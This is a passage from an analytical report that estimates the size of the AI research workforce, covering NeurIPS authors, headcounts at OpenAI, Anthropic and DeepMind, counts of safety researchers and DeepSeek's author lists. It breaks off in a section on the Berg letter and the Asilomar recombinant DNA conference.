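Comparisons over time face a similar problem. Carnegie traced 33% of the 2022 authors and 40% of the 2025 authors. If Chinese universities began to encourage complete profiles in those years, China's share would have risen without anyone moving. This could explain some of the rise of more than 13 points, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, especially since MacroPolo and The Economist also found a large increase.

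### Students, companies and women

Many of the researchers in these counts are still students. Digital Science, a data company, found that 47% of active AI researchers in China were students, compared with 30% in the West, according to La Nación. MacroPolo counted graduate students under the university where they were studying, and Carnegie says it kept the same method. This probably helps explain why Peking University and Tsinghua University ranked first and second among workplaces in 2025, while Google ranked first in 2022.

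Digital Science counted 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by one of Carnegie's researchers. The ratio is 3.6 to one, compared with 1.2 to one among NeurIPS authors. Students account for only part of the difference. If 47% of the Chinese group and 30% of the American group are students, excluding them leaves about 27,000 and 9,800 researchers, a ratio of 2.8 to one. China's advantage is much smaller at a selective conference than in AI publishing as a whole.

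A student may be less valuable to a rival company than someone who has trained several large models, but students will be deciding where to work in the next few years. Anyone who wants to influence the profession through its habits and rules would have to reach them early. Counting only experienced researchers would leave out almost half of the Chinese group.

The balance between universities and companies also differs by country. In China, the largest employers of AI researchers in 2024 were public institutions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had 3,453, Tsinghua 2,667 and Peking University 2,123, while Tencent had 992 and Alibaba 633, according to *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The two companies together employed about 3% of China's 52,000 AI researchers.

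In the United States, 68% of AI researchers worked in business by 2019, up from 48% in 2001, according to research described in bb.lv's Russian-language article *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (2026). The researchers matched published papers with the Census Bureau's records of workers and employers, and followed 42,000 people from 2001 to 2021. These records track employment better than online profiles because they show a change of employer whether or not the person announces it. The average age was 37 in business and 42 in universities.

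In the same records, women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in American universities, but only from 19% to 23% in business. About two-thirds of the researchers were in business, so women made up roughly a quarter of the whole group. Element AI's figure for conference authors in 2018 is lower, at 18%, but it covers the whole world and comes from a different kind of record.

Neither figure gives the share of women at NeurIPS in 2025. MacroPolo's list of facts to collect on each author includes education, employer and country but not sex, so studies that copy its method won't be able to report the share of women. The American data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the hiring that followed it. If women are still less common in companies than in universities, a sample with too many academics will overstate their share of the field.

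### Estimating all publishing researchers from two conferences

Under certain conditions, comparing two conferences' authors can show how many publishing researchers each conference misses, which data from a single conference cannot. Biologists developed this method for counting fish. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. If a tenth of a later catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

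For researchers, let *n*₁ be the number of authors at one conference, *n*₂ the number at another, and *m* the number who appear at both. If the conferences draw on the same population independently, the share of the second group who were also in the first, *m* ÷ *n*₂, should equal the first group's share of the whole population, *n*₁ ÷ *N*. Rearranging gives

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has 100,000 publishing AI researchers, and that each has a 16% chance of appearing at one conference and, independently, a 16% chance of appearing at another. Each conference then has 16,000 authors, and about 2,560 people appear at both. The formula gives 16,000 × 16,000 ÷ 2,560, or 100,000, the correct total.

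Researchers are not all equally likely to appear at a conference. Suppose instead that 20,000 very active people each have a 60% chance of appearing at each conference, and the other 80,000 each have a 5% chance. Each conference still has 16,000 authors, but now about 7,400 people appear at both, nearly all of them from the active group. The formula gives about 34,600, just over a third of the true total of 100,000.

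For AI conferences, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. People with large research groups, plenty of computing power and experience of what reviewers want are more likely to have papers accepted at both conferences, which makes the overlap too large. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum.

Other errors can raise the estimate. If one conference specialises in language and the other in images, few people will attend both, and the estimate will be too high. Failing to recognise the same person under two spellings also raises it. In the second example, missing a tenth of the matches would raise the estimate from 34,600 to about 38,400. Treating two people with the same name as one would lower it. This is a practical problem, since one paper in the NeurIPS fact sheet for 2025 lists the name Yang Yue twice. Unique account numbers, such as those on a submission website,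 would be safer than names.

No version of the formula can count people who never publish. They have no chance of appearing at either conference, so they add nothing to *n*₁, *n*₂ or *m*.

### The researchers who do not publish

Frontier AI companies keep much of their most important work secret, so the authors at NeurIPS may not include the people who matter most to developing frontier models. A company that publishes a better training method loses its advantage over competitors. It may let the researchers who developed the method publish on less commercially sensitive subjects or older methods, but it does not have to let them publish at all. DeepSeek is a partial exception because it names its research staff on papers about its models.

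The sizes of the groups support this concern. The *International Agreement* estimated that the leading companies had about 5,000 technical staff. Even if all of them had published at NeurIPS in 2025, they would have made up less than a fifth of its 25,677 authors. Most of the people in Carnegie's sample are therefore not building frontier models.

The Economist examined 483 people whom OpenAI had credited on GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, according to La Nación. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35% had a Chinese first degree. The gap suggests that American frontier companies depend less on researchers from China than conference data imply.

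The OpenAI list is a poor match for a list of authors, though, because it includes marketing staff, designers and managers. Fifteen per cent of 483 is about 72 people. If all 72 were researchers and only 207 people on the list did research, the share among researchers would be 35% after all. A leaked staff list from Meta's superintelligence laboratory suggests a higher share, since half of its researchers came from China. Lists from two companies can't settle the matter, and OpenAI may hire differently from Meta.

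NeurIPS is more useful as a measure of the people frontier companies might hire. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up who stayed in the United States, 41 now work at companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest American technology firms. Many had moved there from universities after 2019. One of the ten who went to China, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Companies also recruit at the conference. KrASIA reported that Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had stands at NeurIPS to attract researchers who might return to China.

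A government that wanted a register of advanced researchers could start from NeurIPS author lists, which are public and contain far fewer irrelevant people than a LinkedIn search for AI skills. The lists would include students and academics who may later join a frontier company. The government would still need the companies' staff records to find researchers who stopped publishing when they joined.

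## Counting the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Frontier AI companies keep their staff lists private, but a company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to disclose roughly how many people it employs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees as of 30 September. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the number on page 228 of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so this figure is firmer than any available for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

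### Growth since 2023

Anthropic began 2023 with 85 employees, and OpenAI had 375 that February. By late 2023, Anthropic had 300 and OpenAI had 770, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. It grew to 5,300 over the next 21 months, so at least 4,360 of its employees, or 82%, had been there for less than two years.

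An unsourced figure of about 2,500 employees for Anthropic circulated in early 2026, and the company's IPO prospectus makes it plausible. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206% from a year earlier, which implies about $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025. It also reports twelve-month revenue per employee of $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Dividing $2.5 billion by $1.4 million gives about 1,800 employees in September 2025. The true number was probably a little higher, because the $2.5 billion covers only nine months.

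OpenAI's latest figure is older and rests on weaker evidence. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Hiring at a steady pace would have brought OpenAI to about 6,900 by the end of September, but companies often miss hiring targets.

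Google DeepMind is a division of Google and does not sell its own shares, so it has no prospectus that would give its headcount. The figure usually given in early 2026 was about 6,000, again without a clear source. Its growth is also hard to measure because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, in April 2023. A comparison with DeepMind before the merger would count the people from Google Brain as new staff.

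| Company | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | End of 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | – | 4,500 (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 940 | 5,300 (September 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | – | About 6,000 (early 2026, unsourced) |

Meta's total headcount doesn't show the size of its AI units, since most of its employees work on social networks and advertising. Including data labellers in headcounts would make xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, look larger than a competitor that pays an outside firm for the same work. In March 2026, xAI had 27 open posts for "human data" work, such as labelling examples for training, according to *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. Other companies tend to buy this work from contractors or advertise it less openly.

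Companies with similar growth can also have very different turnover. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for every one it lost. The ratio was 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. A net gain of 100 engineers means about 160 arrivals and 60 departures at Anthropic's ratio, but about 690 arrivals and 590 departures at Google's.

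### From headcount to technical staff

None of these headcounts separates researchers and engineers from other staff, but job advertisements give some idea of the split. In March 2026, sales and related work made up 31% of open posts at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

These shares describe the people a company wants to hire, who may differ from those it already employs. As Denain and Hutcheson warn, one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none, and 20 open posts may belong to a team that does not exist yet. The share of existing staff in sales probably lies between the older and newer percentages, because most employees joined before or during the change. Anthropic's plans are consistent with that change. In September 2025 the company intended to triple its workforce outside the United States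 and expand its applied AI team fivefold that year to meet customer demand, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025).

The next deduction is for legal, finance, recruitment and other support staff. The advertisements analysed do not give a total for these, so the calculation below assumes they make up 15% to 25% of headcount.

| Step | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
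|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 4,500 | 5,300 |
| Subtract sales and related staff | 810 to 1,260 | 900 to 1,640 |
| Subtract support staff (assumed) | 675 to 1,125 | 795 to 1,325 |
| Technical staff | About 2,100 to 3,000 | About 2,300 to 3,600 |

The table leaves out engineers who help customers install and use AI because they fall under sales in the job data, though many of them write software full time. They made up 17% of open posts at OpenAI and 11% at Anthropic. If they make up the same shares of existing staff, including them would add about 765 people at OpenAI and 580 at Anthropic.

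Researchers are a much smaller group. If their share of the whole workforce matches the research share of open posts, OpenAI has about 315 researchers and Anthropic about 640. Both figures are probably too low, since the companies had fewer sales posts to fill when they hired their earlier staff.

Contributor lists offer a partial check on these estimates. OpenAI credited 483 people on GPT-5, less than a quarter of even the lower estimate of its technical staff. Both numbers can be right, because OpenAI kept hiring after it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many of its engineers work on other models or maintain products. A contributor list is closer to a count of the people who contributed to one model, while the table estimates how many technical people the company could assign to the next one.

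Google DeepMind needs a different calculation because Google's sales organisation sells the Gemini models. If 15% to 25% of 6,000 employees are support staff and almost none are in sales, DeepMind has 4,500 to 5,100 technical staff. It could therefore have far more technical staff than OpenAI had in March 2026, even though its total headcount is only a third larger. This estimate is only as reliable as the 6,000 figure, which is unsourced.

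### The figure of 5,000

The *International Agreement* of 2025 estimated from lists of named contributors that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. This figure is often repeated but is now out of date. By the deductions above, OpenAI and Anthropic alone have between 4,400 and 6,600 technical staff. Adding DeepMind brings the total to between 8,900 and 11,700, before counting Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies.

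Part of the difference is definitional, because contributor lists are more likely to include people who worked on a model than those who maintain an app. Growth explains much of the rest. Applying the same deductions to Anthropic's roughly 1,800 employees in September 2025 gives about 800 to 1,200 technical staff. A year later the company had at least 1,100 more, and probably about 2,000 more. An inspectorate using the previous autumn's figure would have missed more people at Anthropic than the company had employed that autumn.

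### The few hundred core researchers

There is much less evidence that only a few hundred people really matter. The most specific version of this claim comes from a 2025 interview with David Luan, who ran an Amazon laboratory at the time and had good reason to know who the strongest researchers were. According to If Anyone Builds It, a website that carries a version of the treaty, he put the number of people he would trust with a huge computing budget at "sub-150".

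Luan, however, was describing whom he would trust with the money. A manager with one enormous budget needs only a few people to direct it and will prefer those who have done so before. Such people are bound to be rare when only a few companies can afford training runs of that size. Luan's number therefore does not measure how many others could learn the work if a company gave them the chance. Sam Altman's guess of many thousands of suitable people is about that broader group, so both men could be right.

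The other evidence, from Reuters' interviews and Tencent's shortlist, is no stronger. The treaty's drafters also have a reason to favour a small number. They want inspectors to interview AI researchers and track where they work, and a small number makes that plan look cheaper.

Anthropic's history is a better test of how much a few people matter, though it does not settle the question. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and seven co-founders still control it. Their success in building a second frontier company suggests that such a small group can have a large effect. But OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 after they left, so it evidently managed to replace them.

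More recent moves may help show whether core researchers are irreplaceable. If they are, the companies that lost them should fall behind for longer than it takes to train a successor. By June 2026, Andrej Karpathy, Noam Shazeer, John Jumper and Barret Zoph had all changed employers, according to Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer*, which also describes Google as losing people and struggling with coding models. One disappointing season at Google is too little evidence to settle the question, especially since weak models may themselves cause staff to leave.

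### What pay shows about scarcity

In 2025 Meta began offering some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. The offers show that Meta thought certain researchers were scarce, but they don't show how many such people exist or whether Meta was right.

The amount of money that researchers control also affects their pay. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025. Making all of that computing 1% more efficient would have saved $73 million that year, or about $6 million a month. An employer might reasonably pay a very large salary to someone who could do this, even if several hundred other people could too, because it would lose those savings for every month it spent looking for a cheaper candidate.

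Employers may also be paying for what a person knows. A researcher hired from a competitor may know which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. That knowledge makes the person valuable for a year or two, until it goes out of date, whether or not they are unusually talented.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. This suggests that Meta's choice of whom to approach was partly arbitrary, though an employer trying to control its wage bill has a reason to take this view. Some of his staff turned the offers down, which he attributed to belief in the company's mission. They also kept shares in a company that was growing very fast, so it is hard to tell how much money they gave up by staying.

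Share prices make pay an even poorer guide to ability. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. At that price, about 600 employees each held shares worth more than $100 million, and about 5,100, or 96% of the staff, each held more than $1 million, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese article drawing on CNN. The figures come from Hill.com, which tracks shareholdings in private companies. IBTimes UK points out that Anthropic's filing does not show how much each employee holds, so the figures must be partly estimates.

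Those 600 people are not necessarily the core, because the value of someone's shares doesn't show how hard they are to replace. Hill.com's founder, Andrew Benson, said that joining early mattered far more than seniority, and that a junior employee from 2023 or 2024 had probably done better than a senior one who joined in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for staff to sell shares at about $25.91. A holding worth $31 million at that price was worth about $100 million by November.

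Average pay doesn't show whether a company has a small core of staff either. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards. The same average could come from 110 similar packages, or from ten people with £20 million each and 100 with about £580,000, which would suggest a small core.

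### Counting safety researchers

Stephen McAleese has produced the most detailed public count of safety researchers by listing organisations and estimating the full-time equivalents (FTE) at each. In 2022 he estimated a total of about 400, of whom 300 did technical work. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised the estimate to about 600 in technical research and 500 in other safety work, such as policy and campaigning.

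The largest technical team on his list is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which he puts at 50 FTE. He gives Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. He also counts 31 at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The four companies together account for 90 FTE, or 15% of the technical total.

McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. He tried to include teams that work full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He therefore probably missed people who do safety work part-time in product teams.

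Readers thought the company numbers were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese agreed that his company numbers could be too low. Other readers objected that the list omitted organisations, including Chinese institutes, and academics who work on safety but don't call it that. Some counts are too high, because university centres with broad interests also employ people whose work has little to do with advanced AI.

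McAleese's 2022 version showed fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but his 2025 version showed more than 100. One reader argued that if each new edition finds people the last one missed, the true number of technical FTE in 2025 may be 50% to 100% above the current total, or about 900 to 1,200. A change in McAleese's method weakens this argument. The old version assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, while the new one uses each organisation's present size for every year since it was founded. DeepMind therefore appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, its first year. This change would raise the early figures even if he had found no new organisations.

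The same problem makes the growth rate uncertain. A rise from 300 to 600 in three years is about 26% a year, while the curve McAleese fitted to his revised data gives 21%. Anthropic's headcount more than tripled in 2024, and safety teams have to grow just as fast to keep their share of the staff. Much of the hiring may have been for sales, so capabilities research did not necessarily triple.

### The safety share under two definitions

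Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from March 2026, that the people at the companies who focus on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries about 200 to 400 passengers, so her comparison allows for two to five times the 85 FTE that McAleese gives for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Olson called the investment in safety a rounding error beside the money spent on making systems more powerful.

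Whether safety researchers make up an equally small share of people depends on how the share is defined. McAleese's figure of 40 safety researchers at Anthropic in September 2025 was about 2% of the company's roughly 1,800 employees, but that total includes lawyers, sales staff and others who do neither safety nor capabilities research.

If research made up 12% of Anthropic's staff, as it later did of its open posts, the company had about 216 researchers. The same 40 people would then be 19% of researchers, roughly eight times their share of all staff. If research was 25% of staff, they would be 9% of researchers. Either percentage would double if McAleese missed half of the safety researchers. A critic could therefore report 2% of all staff and the company 19% of researchers, both based on the same 40 people.

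Comparisons across the whole field vary even more. McAleese counted 604 active technical safety FTE in 2025. The *International Agreement*'s 5,000 technical staff outnumber them by about eight to one, and the 25,677 NeurIPS authors by about 43 to one, although both larger groups include some safety researchers. Benjamin Todd's figures gave a ratio of a thousand to one.

Reorganisations can also change the count without changing the work. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, addii ai vertici e team sciolti*, OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which assessed the most serious dangers of its models, in late July 2026 and divided the team's work among several groups. OpenAI said that this would bring safety closer to the development of its models. A count of dedicated teams would show the same fall whether that happens or, as critics may suspect, safety matters less without a team of its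 own.

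## DeepSeek's research staff, read from its author lists

DeepSeek, which grew out of its founder's hedge fund, names hundreds of its staff in the technical reports on its models. Outsiders can use these names to look up where individual employees trained and worked. Zegart and Johnston (2025) did this for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. Their update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, covers 356 people across seven papers and was published in June 2026 by the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University.

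### From names to careers

Zegart and Johnston searched for each name in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, and recorded the institution listed on that person's papers each year. Someone whose papers list a university in Beijing in 2018, one in California in 2021 and one in Beijing in 2023 counts as having gone to the United States and returned. Of the 223 authors, 211 had a profile and 201 had at least one known affiliation.

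This method tracks publications rather than degrees or jobs. It misses a student who spent three years abroad without publishing, and it counts a short visit that led to one paper as a year's stay.

DeepSeek's author lists also include people who are not researchers. The company's first paper, from January 2024, had 86 authors and a separate list of 53 other contributors, of whom 36 were data annotators (people who prepare and label training examples). Later papers listed 40 of those 53 contributors as authors. The 2025 study calls all 223 authors researchers, although they include annotators and business staff. The update's stricter inclusion rule probably removed such people.

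Some of the reports sort their authors by job. The first two rows below come from Zegart and Johnston, and the last is a count of the names in DeepSeek's own model report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In the first two rows, the research column includes two people who also had another role.

| Report | Research and engineering | Data annotation | Business and compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 107 | 31 | 18 | 156 |
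| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 150 | 30 | 17 | 197 |
| DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | 270 | None listed | 48 | 318 |

### Turnover between papers

The figure of 356 includes everyone who met the update's rule at any point over more than two years, so it is larger than the staff at any one time. The V4 report names 318 people, so at least 38 of the 356 are missing from it. Some had left, and others may have been working on something else.

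The V4 report marks ten of its 270 researchers and engineers as departed. One of them, Ruan Chong, left in early 2025, more than a year before the report came out, according to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026). The same page, written about a month before V4, puts the whole company at about 200 staff, including more than 100 researchers. Ten departures cannot explain the gap between 200 and 318, so LabIndex's estimate was probably too low or left out some kinds of staff.

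Zegart and Johnston's "Key Team" consists of the 31 people who signed all five of the early papers. Its membership depends heavily on one paper, a June 2024 report on a coding model that had only 39 authors. Nobody outside those 39 could qualify, however important they were to DeepSeek's other models.

The Hoover Institution reports that the Key Team still had 31 members across all seven papers, which is hard to reconcile with the author lists. Anyone named on all seven papers must also be named on the first five, so the group cannot have grown. One of the original 31, Fuli Luo, is not on the V4 list, and three others are on it but marked as departed. The researchers may have changed how they matched names, but at most 30 of the original 31 could be on all seven papers.

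### Where the staff trained

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any affiliation in the United States | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five years or more in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with known careers had never worked or studied outside China, as far as their publications show. The update has no affiliations for 85 people, almost a quarter of the total. The share for all authors would be 65% if those 85 had all stayed in China and 41% if none had. The higher figure is more plausible, because the people without affiliations in the 2025 study had published very little and were probably at the start of their careers.

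Of the 49 people with American affiliations in the 2025 study, 31 had those affiliations for only one year. Nine had them for five years or more, and three of those nine were still at American institutions. In the update, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and people who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there. This last result is weak because it is based on only 13 long-stayers.

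Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has two problems: it trains researchers who then leave, and China now produces frontier researchers who never needed American training. Their figures support the second conclusion much better than the first. Everyone in the sample had worked on a DeepSeek model, and people who settle in the United States rarely join a Chinese company, so a high rate of return to China was almost guaranteed. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this bias by starting with researchers already at American institutions, and found that most of them stayed.

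### Other people with the same name

Some of the careers in the 2025 study look wrong. The American affiliations include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer, a cancer centre in Texas and a manufacturer of fuel cells. Dejian Yang, a core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, appears to have worked in Britain at Pharmaron, a drug-research company. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears to have moved repeatedly between China and the United States, which is odd because he ran a hedge fund in China. Most likely, OpenAlex has combined the papers of different people with the same name. Many Chinese names become identical in Latin letters, and even the V4 report lists the name Yao Li twice.

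Such mistakes add countries and citations to a person's record. They probably make the staff look more international than they are, so the true share who never left China may be above 54%. They also weaken the finding that the 80 people with American affiliations are the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations. A record that combines two people is likely to show both more citations and more countries, even if neither person gained anything from studying in America.

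The problem seems large enough to matter, judging by the Key Team's figures. In 2025, 14 of the 28 members with known careers had been only at Chinese institutions. A year later, 10 of 31 had, although the group had hardly changed. Some members must have gained foreign affiliations in the database while mostly working at DeepSeek.

### Ordinary people or experienced researchers

In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting, Liang called his company "a bunch of very ordinary people" (Royle 2026, *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*). He has reasons to be modest about his staff. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he does not want to glorify individual researchers, and advertising the company's best people would also make them easier for competitors to recruit.

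Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press believed. They point out that the Key Team had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people listed on OpenAI's o1 system card, a document on the model's safety and testing. But this compares a selected group at DeepSeek with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249, lower than OpenAI's.

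The increase to 681 in the update does not mean that DeepSeek hired more experienced people. Each citation of the R1 paper adds one to the citation count of each of its roughly 200 authors, including those who had published nothing before. The Hoover Institution acknowledges that the rise partly reflects the attention DeepSeek's 2025 papers received. Counting only citations from before each person joined would measure experience better.

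None of these figures shows how much anyone contributed to a model, and neither does the order of names in the V4 report, which is alphabetical by first name. The R1 paper marks 18 of its 194 authors as core contributors but does not explain what they did.

### Different customs for giving credit

OpenAI listed 483 contributors to GPT-5, about one and a half times as many people as DeepSeek listed for V4. But OpenAI's reported headcount in March 2026 was about 14 times the number of people DeepSeek listed, and OpenAI's growth after GPT-5 cannot explain most of the gap between these ratios. DeepSeek's list seems to cover most of the company, while OpenAI's covers the people it associates with one product.

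Authorship customs can also change within one company. DeepSeek's first paper did not yet credit annotators or business staff as authors, so part of the increase from 86 authors to 318 in just over two years comes from a change in who is credited. The number of researchers and engineers is safer to compare over time, and it rose by 80% between V3 and V4.

### How small a near-frontier team can be

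DeepSeek estimated that *DeepSeek-V4* was about three to six months behind the best models at reasoning when it came out. The company also rated it slightly below the leading closed models on tasks that require an agent to use tools. DeepSeek was assessing its own product, but it acknowledged a gap it would have preferred not to have. About 270 researchers and engineers were therefore enough to come close to the frontier in early 2026. OpenAI had about eight to eleven times as many technical staff at the time, by the estimate in the previous section.

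A narrow focus explains some of this difference. Liang said that DeepSeek does "very few things", and ChinaTalk reports that the company considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them. Many of OpenAI's engineers maintain products and serve customers, so its larger staff does not show that building a frontier model takes thousands of people. DeepSeek's staff also have unusual freedom to choose their own projects. Liang told the meeting that he hopes assigned work takes up no more than half of their time. If that happens, its 270 researchers and engineers will do no more assigned work than 135 people assigned full-time.

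A few hundred engineers could not repeat DeepSeek's result without comparable funds and hardware. The often-quoted cost of about $6 million for V3 covered only the final training run, and Zegart and Johnston cite estimates of nearly half a billion dollars for the full computing cost. Liang said that Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its AI chips to DeepSeek.

The lists do not show whether a much smaller team could have done the same work. The 18 core contributors to R1 started from V3, which a far larger group had built. Departures from DeepSeek are a little more informative. Ruan Chong, who had worked for Liang since the hedge fund, left in early 2025, and the company still released V3.2 and V4. Daya Guo, a core author of R1, left only shortly before V4 came out, so its release is not evidence of how well DeepSeek does without him.

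### Published research and unlisted labour

One objection to the figure of 270 is that it leaves out people outside DeepSeek whose published work the company relied on. V4 uses the transformer, the basic design behind most large language models, which researchers at Google described in 2017. DeepSeek also adopted Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model during training, and hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information between a model's layers.

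DeepSeek's staff also improved on published research. When they stacked many layers with hyper-connections, training often became unstable. They solved this by restricting the mathematical operation that passes information from one layer to the next, so that it cannot amplify the signal. A team has to understand published research well to find and repair such a fault.

The objection is correct that 270 people could not have developed all of modern AI. But 270 is a fair guide to how many people it takes to approach the frontier given what is already public, which is what an inspectorate or a rival company needs to know. The number needed could rise if leading companies publish less, or fall because DeepSeek releases its own models and methods for others to use.

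Author lists also leave out supporting labour. The V4 report has no annotation category, and it thanks one tester by name and unnamed "other testers". If DeepSeek still had one annotator for every five researchers and engineers, as it did for V3, about 55 annotators would have worked on V4, raising the total from 318 to about 370. Outside contractors could raise it much further, but they can't be counted from the lists, and neither can the people who made the chips and ran the data centres.

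Most of these workers could not build a model, so a register of advanced researchers could leave them out. They matter more for secrecy, because an annotator or technician can report an illegal project without understanding how the model works. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing the project within a year, the illustrative figure from the first section, a project with 318 participants would have about a 96% chance of exposure in that time. A team of DeepSeek's size probably could not stay hidden for long, and it is small enough for a government to monitor.

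## Rules made by researchers themselves in genetics and at NeurIPS

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research before any government told them to. In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. Their letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), is commonly known as the Berg letter, after Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who chaired the group.

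### A pause on two kinds of experiment

Berg had already postponed part of an experiment of his own. In 1971 he was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, called to object that the hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg asked other biologists for their views and then put off moving the hybrid DNA into bacteria, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson was himself involved in this history, as a later director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research and wrote the rules for it.

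By 1973, biologists had an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which made it much easier to join pieces from different species. Participants at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers. The Academy turned to Berg, who met a few colleagues for a day in April 1974 to decide what to recommend.

The signatories asked for a pause on only two types of experiment. The first would use plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, to give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They advised researchers who wanted to put animal DNA into bacteria to think carefully, but did not ask them to stop.

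Much of the field could carry on during the pause, which must have made the request easier to accept. The signatories also promised to observe the pause themselves, and they admitted that they had little data on whether the danger was real. Later accounts can make the pause sound wider than it was. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, for example, describes a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in general.

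### From Asilomar to the funding rules

The signatories also called for an international meeting, held at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Accounts of its size range from about 140 people to 155, partly because some include journalists. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, including 21 from the news media. Of the other 134 participants, 83 came from American institutions and 51 from abroad. They attended by invitation, and Fredrickson writes that Berg had the final say over the list.

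On the last morning, the participants debated a statement that the organisers had written overnight. When Berg called the final vote, about four people voted against it. Two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the Berg letter seven months earlier. Watson had already called for the pause to end without the detailed restrictions that one working group wanted, and Cohen refused to approve a text whose wording he had not seen.

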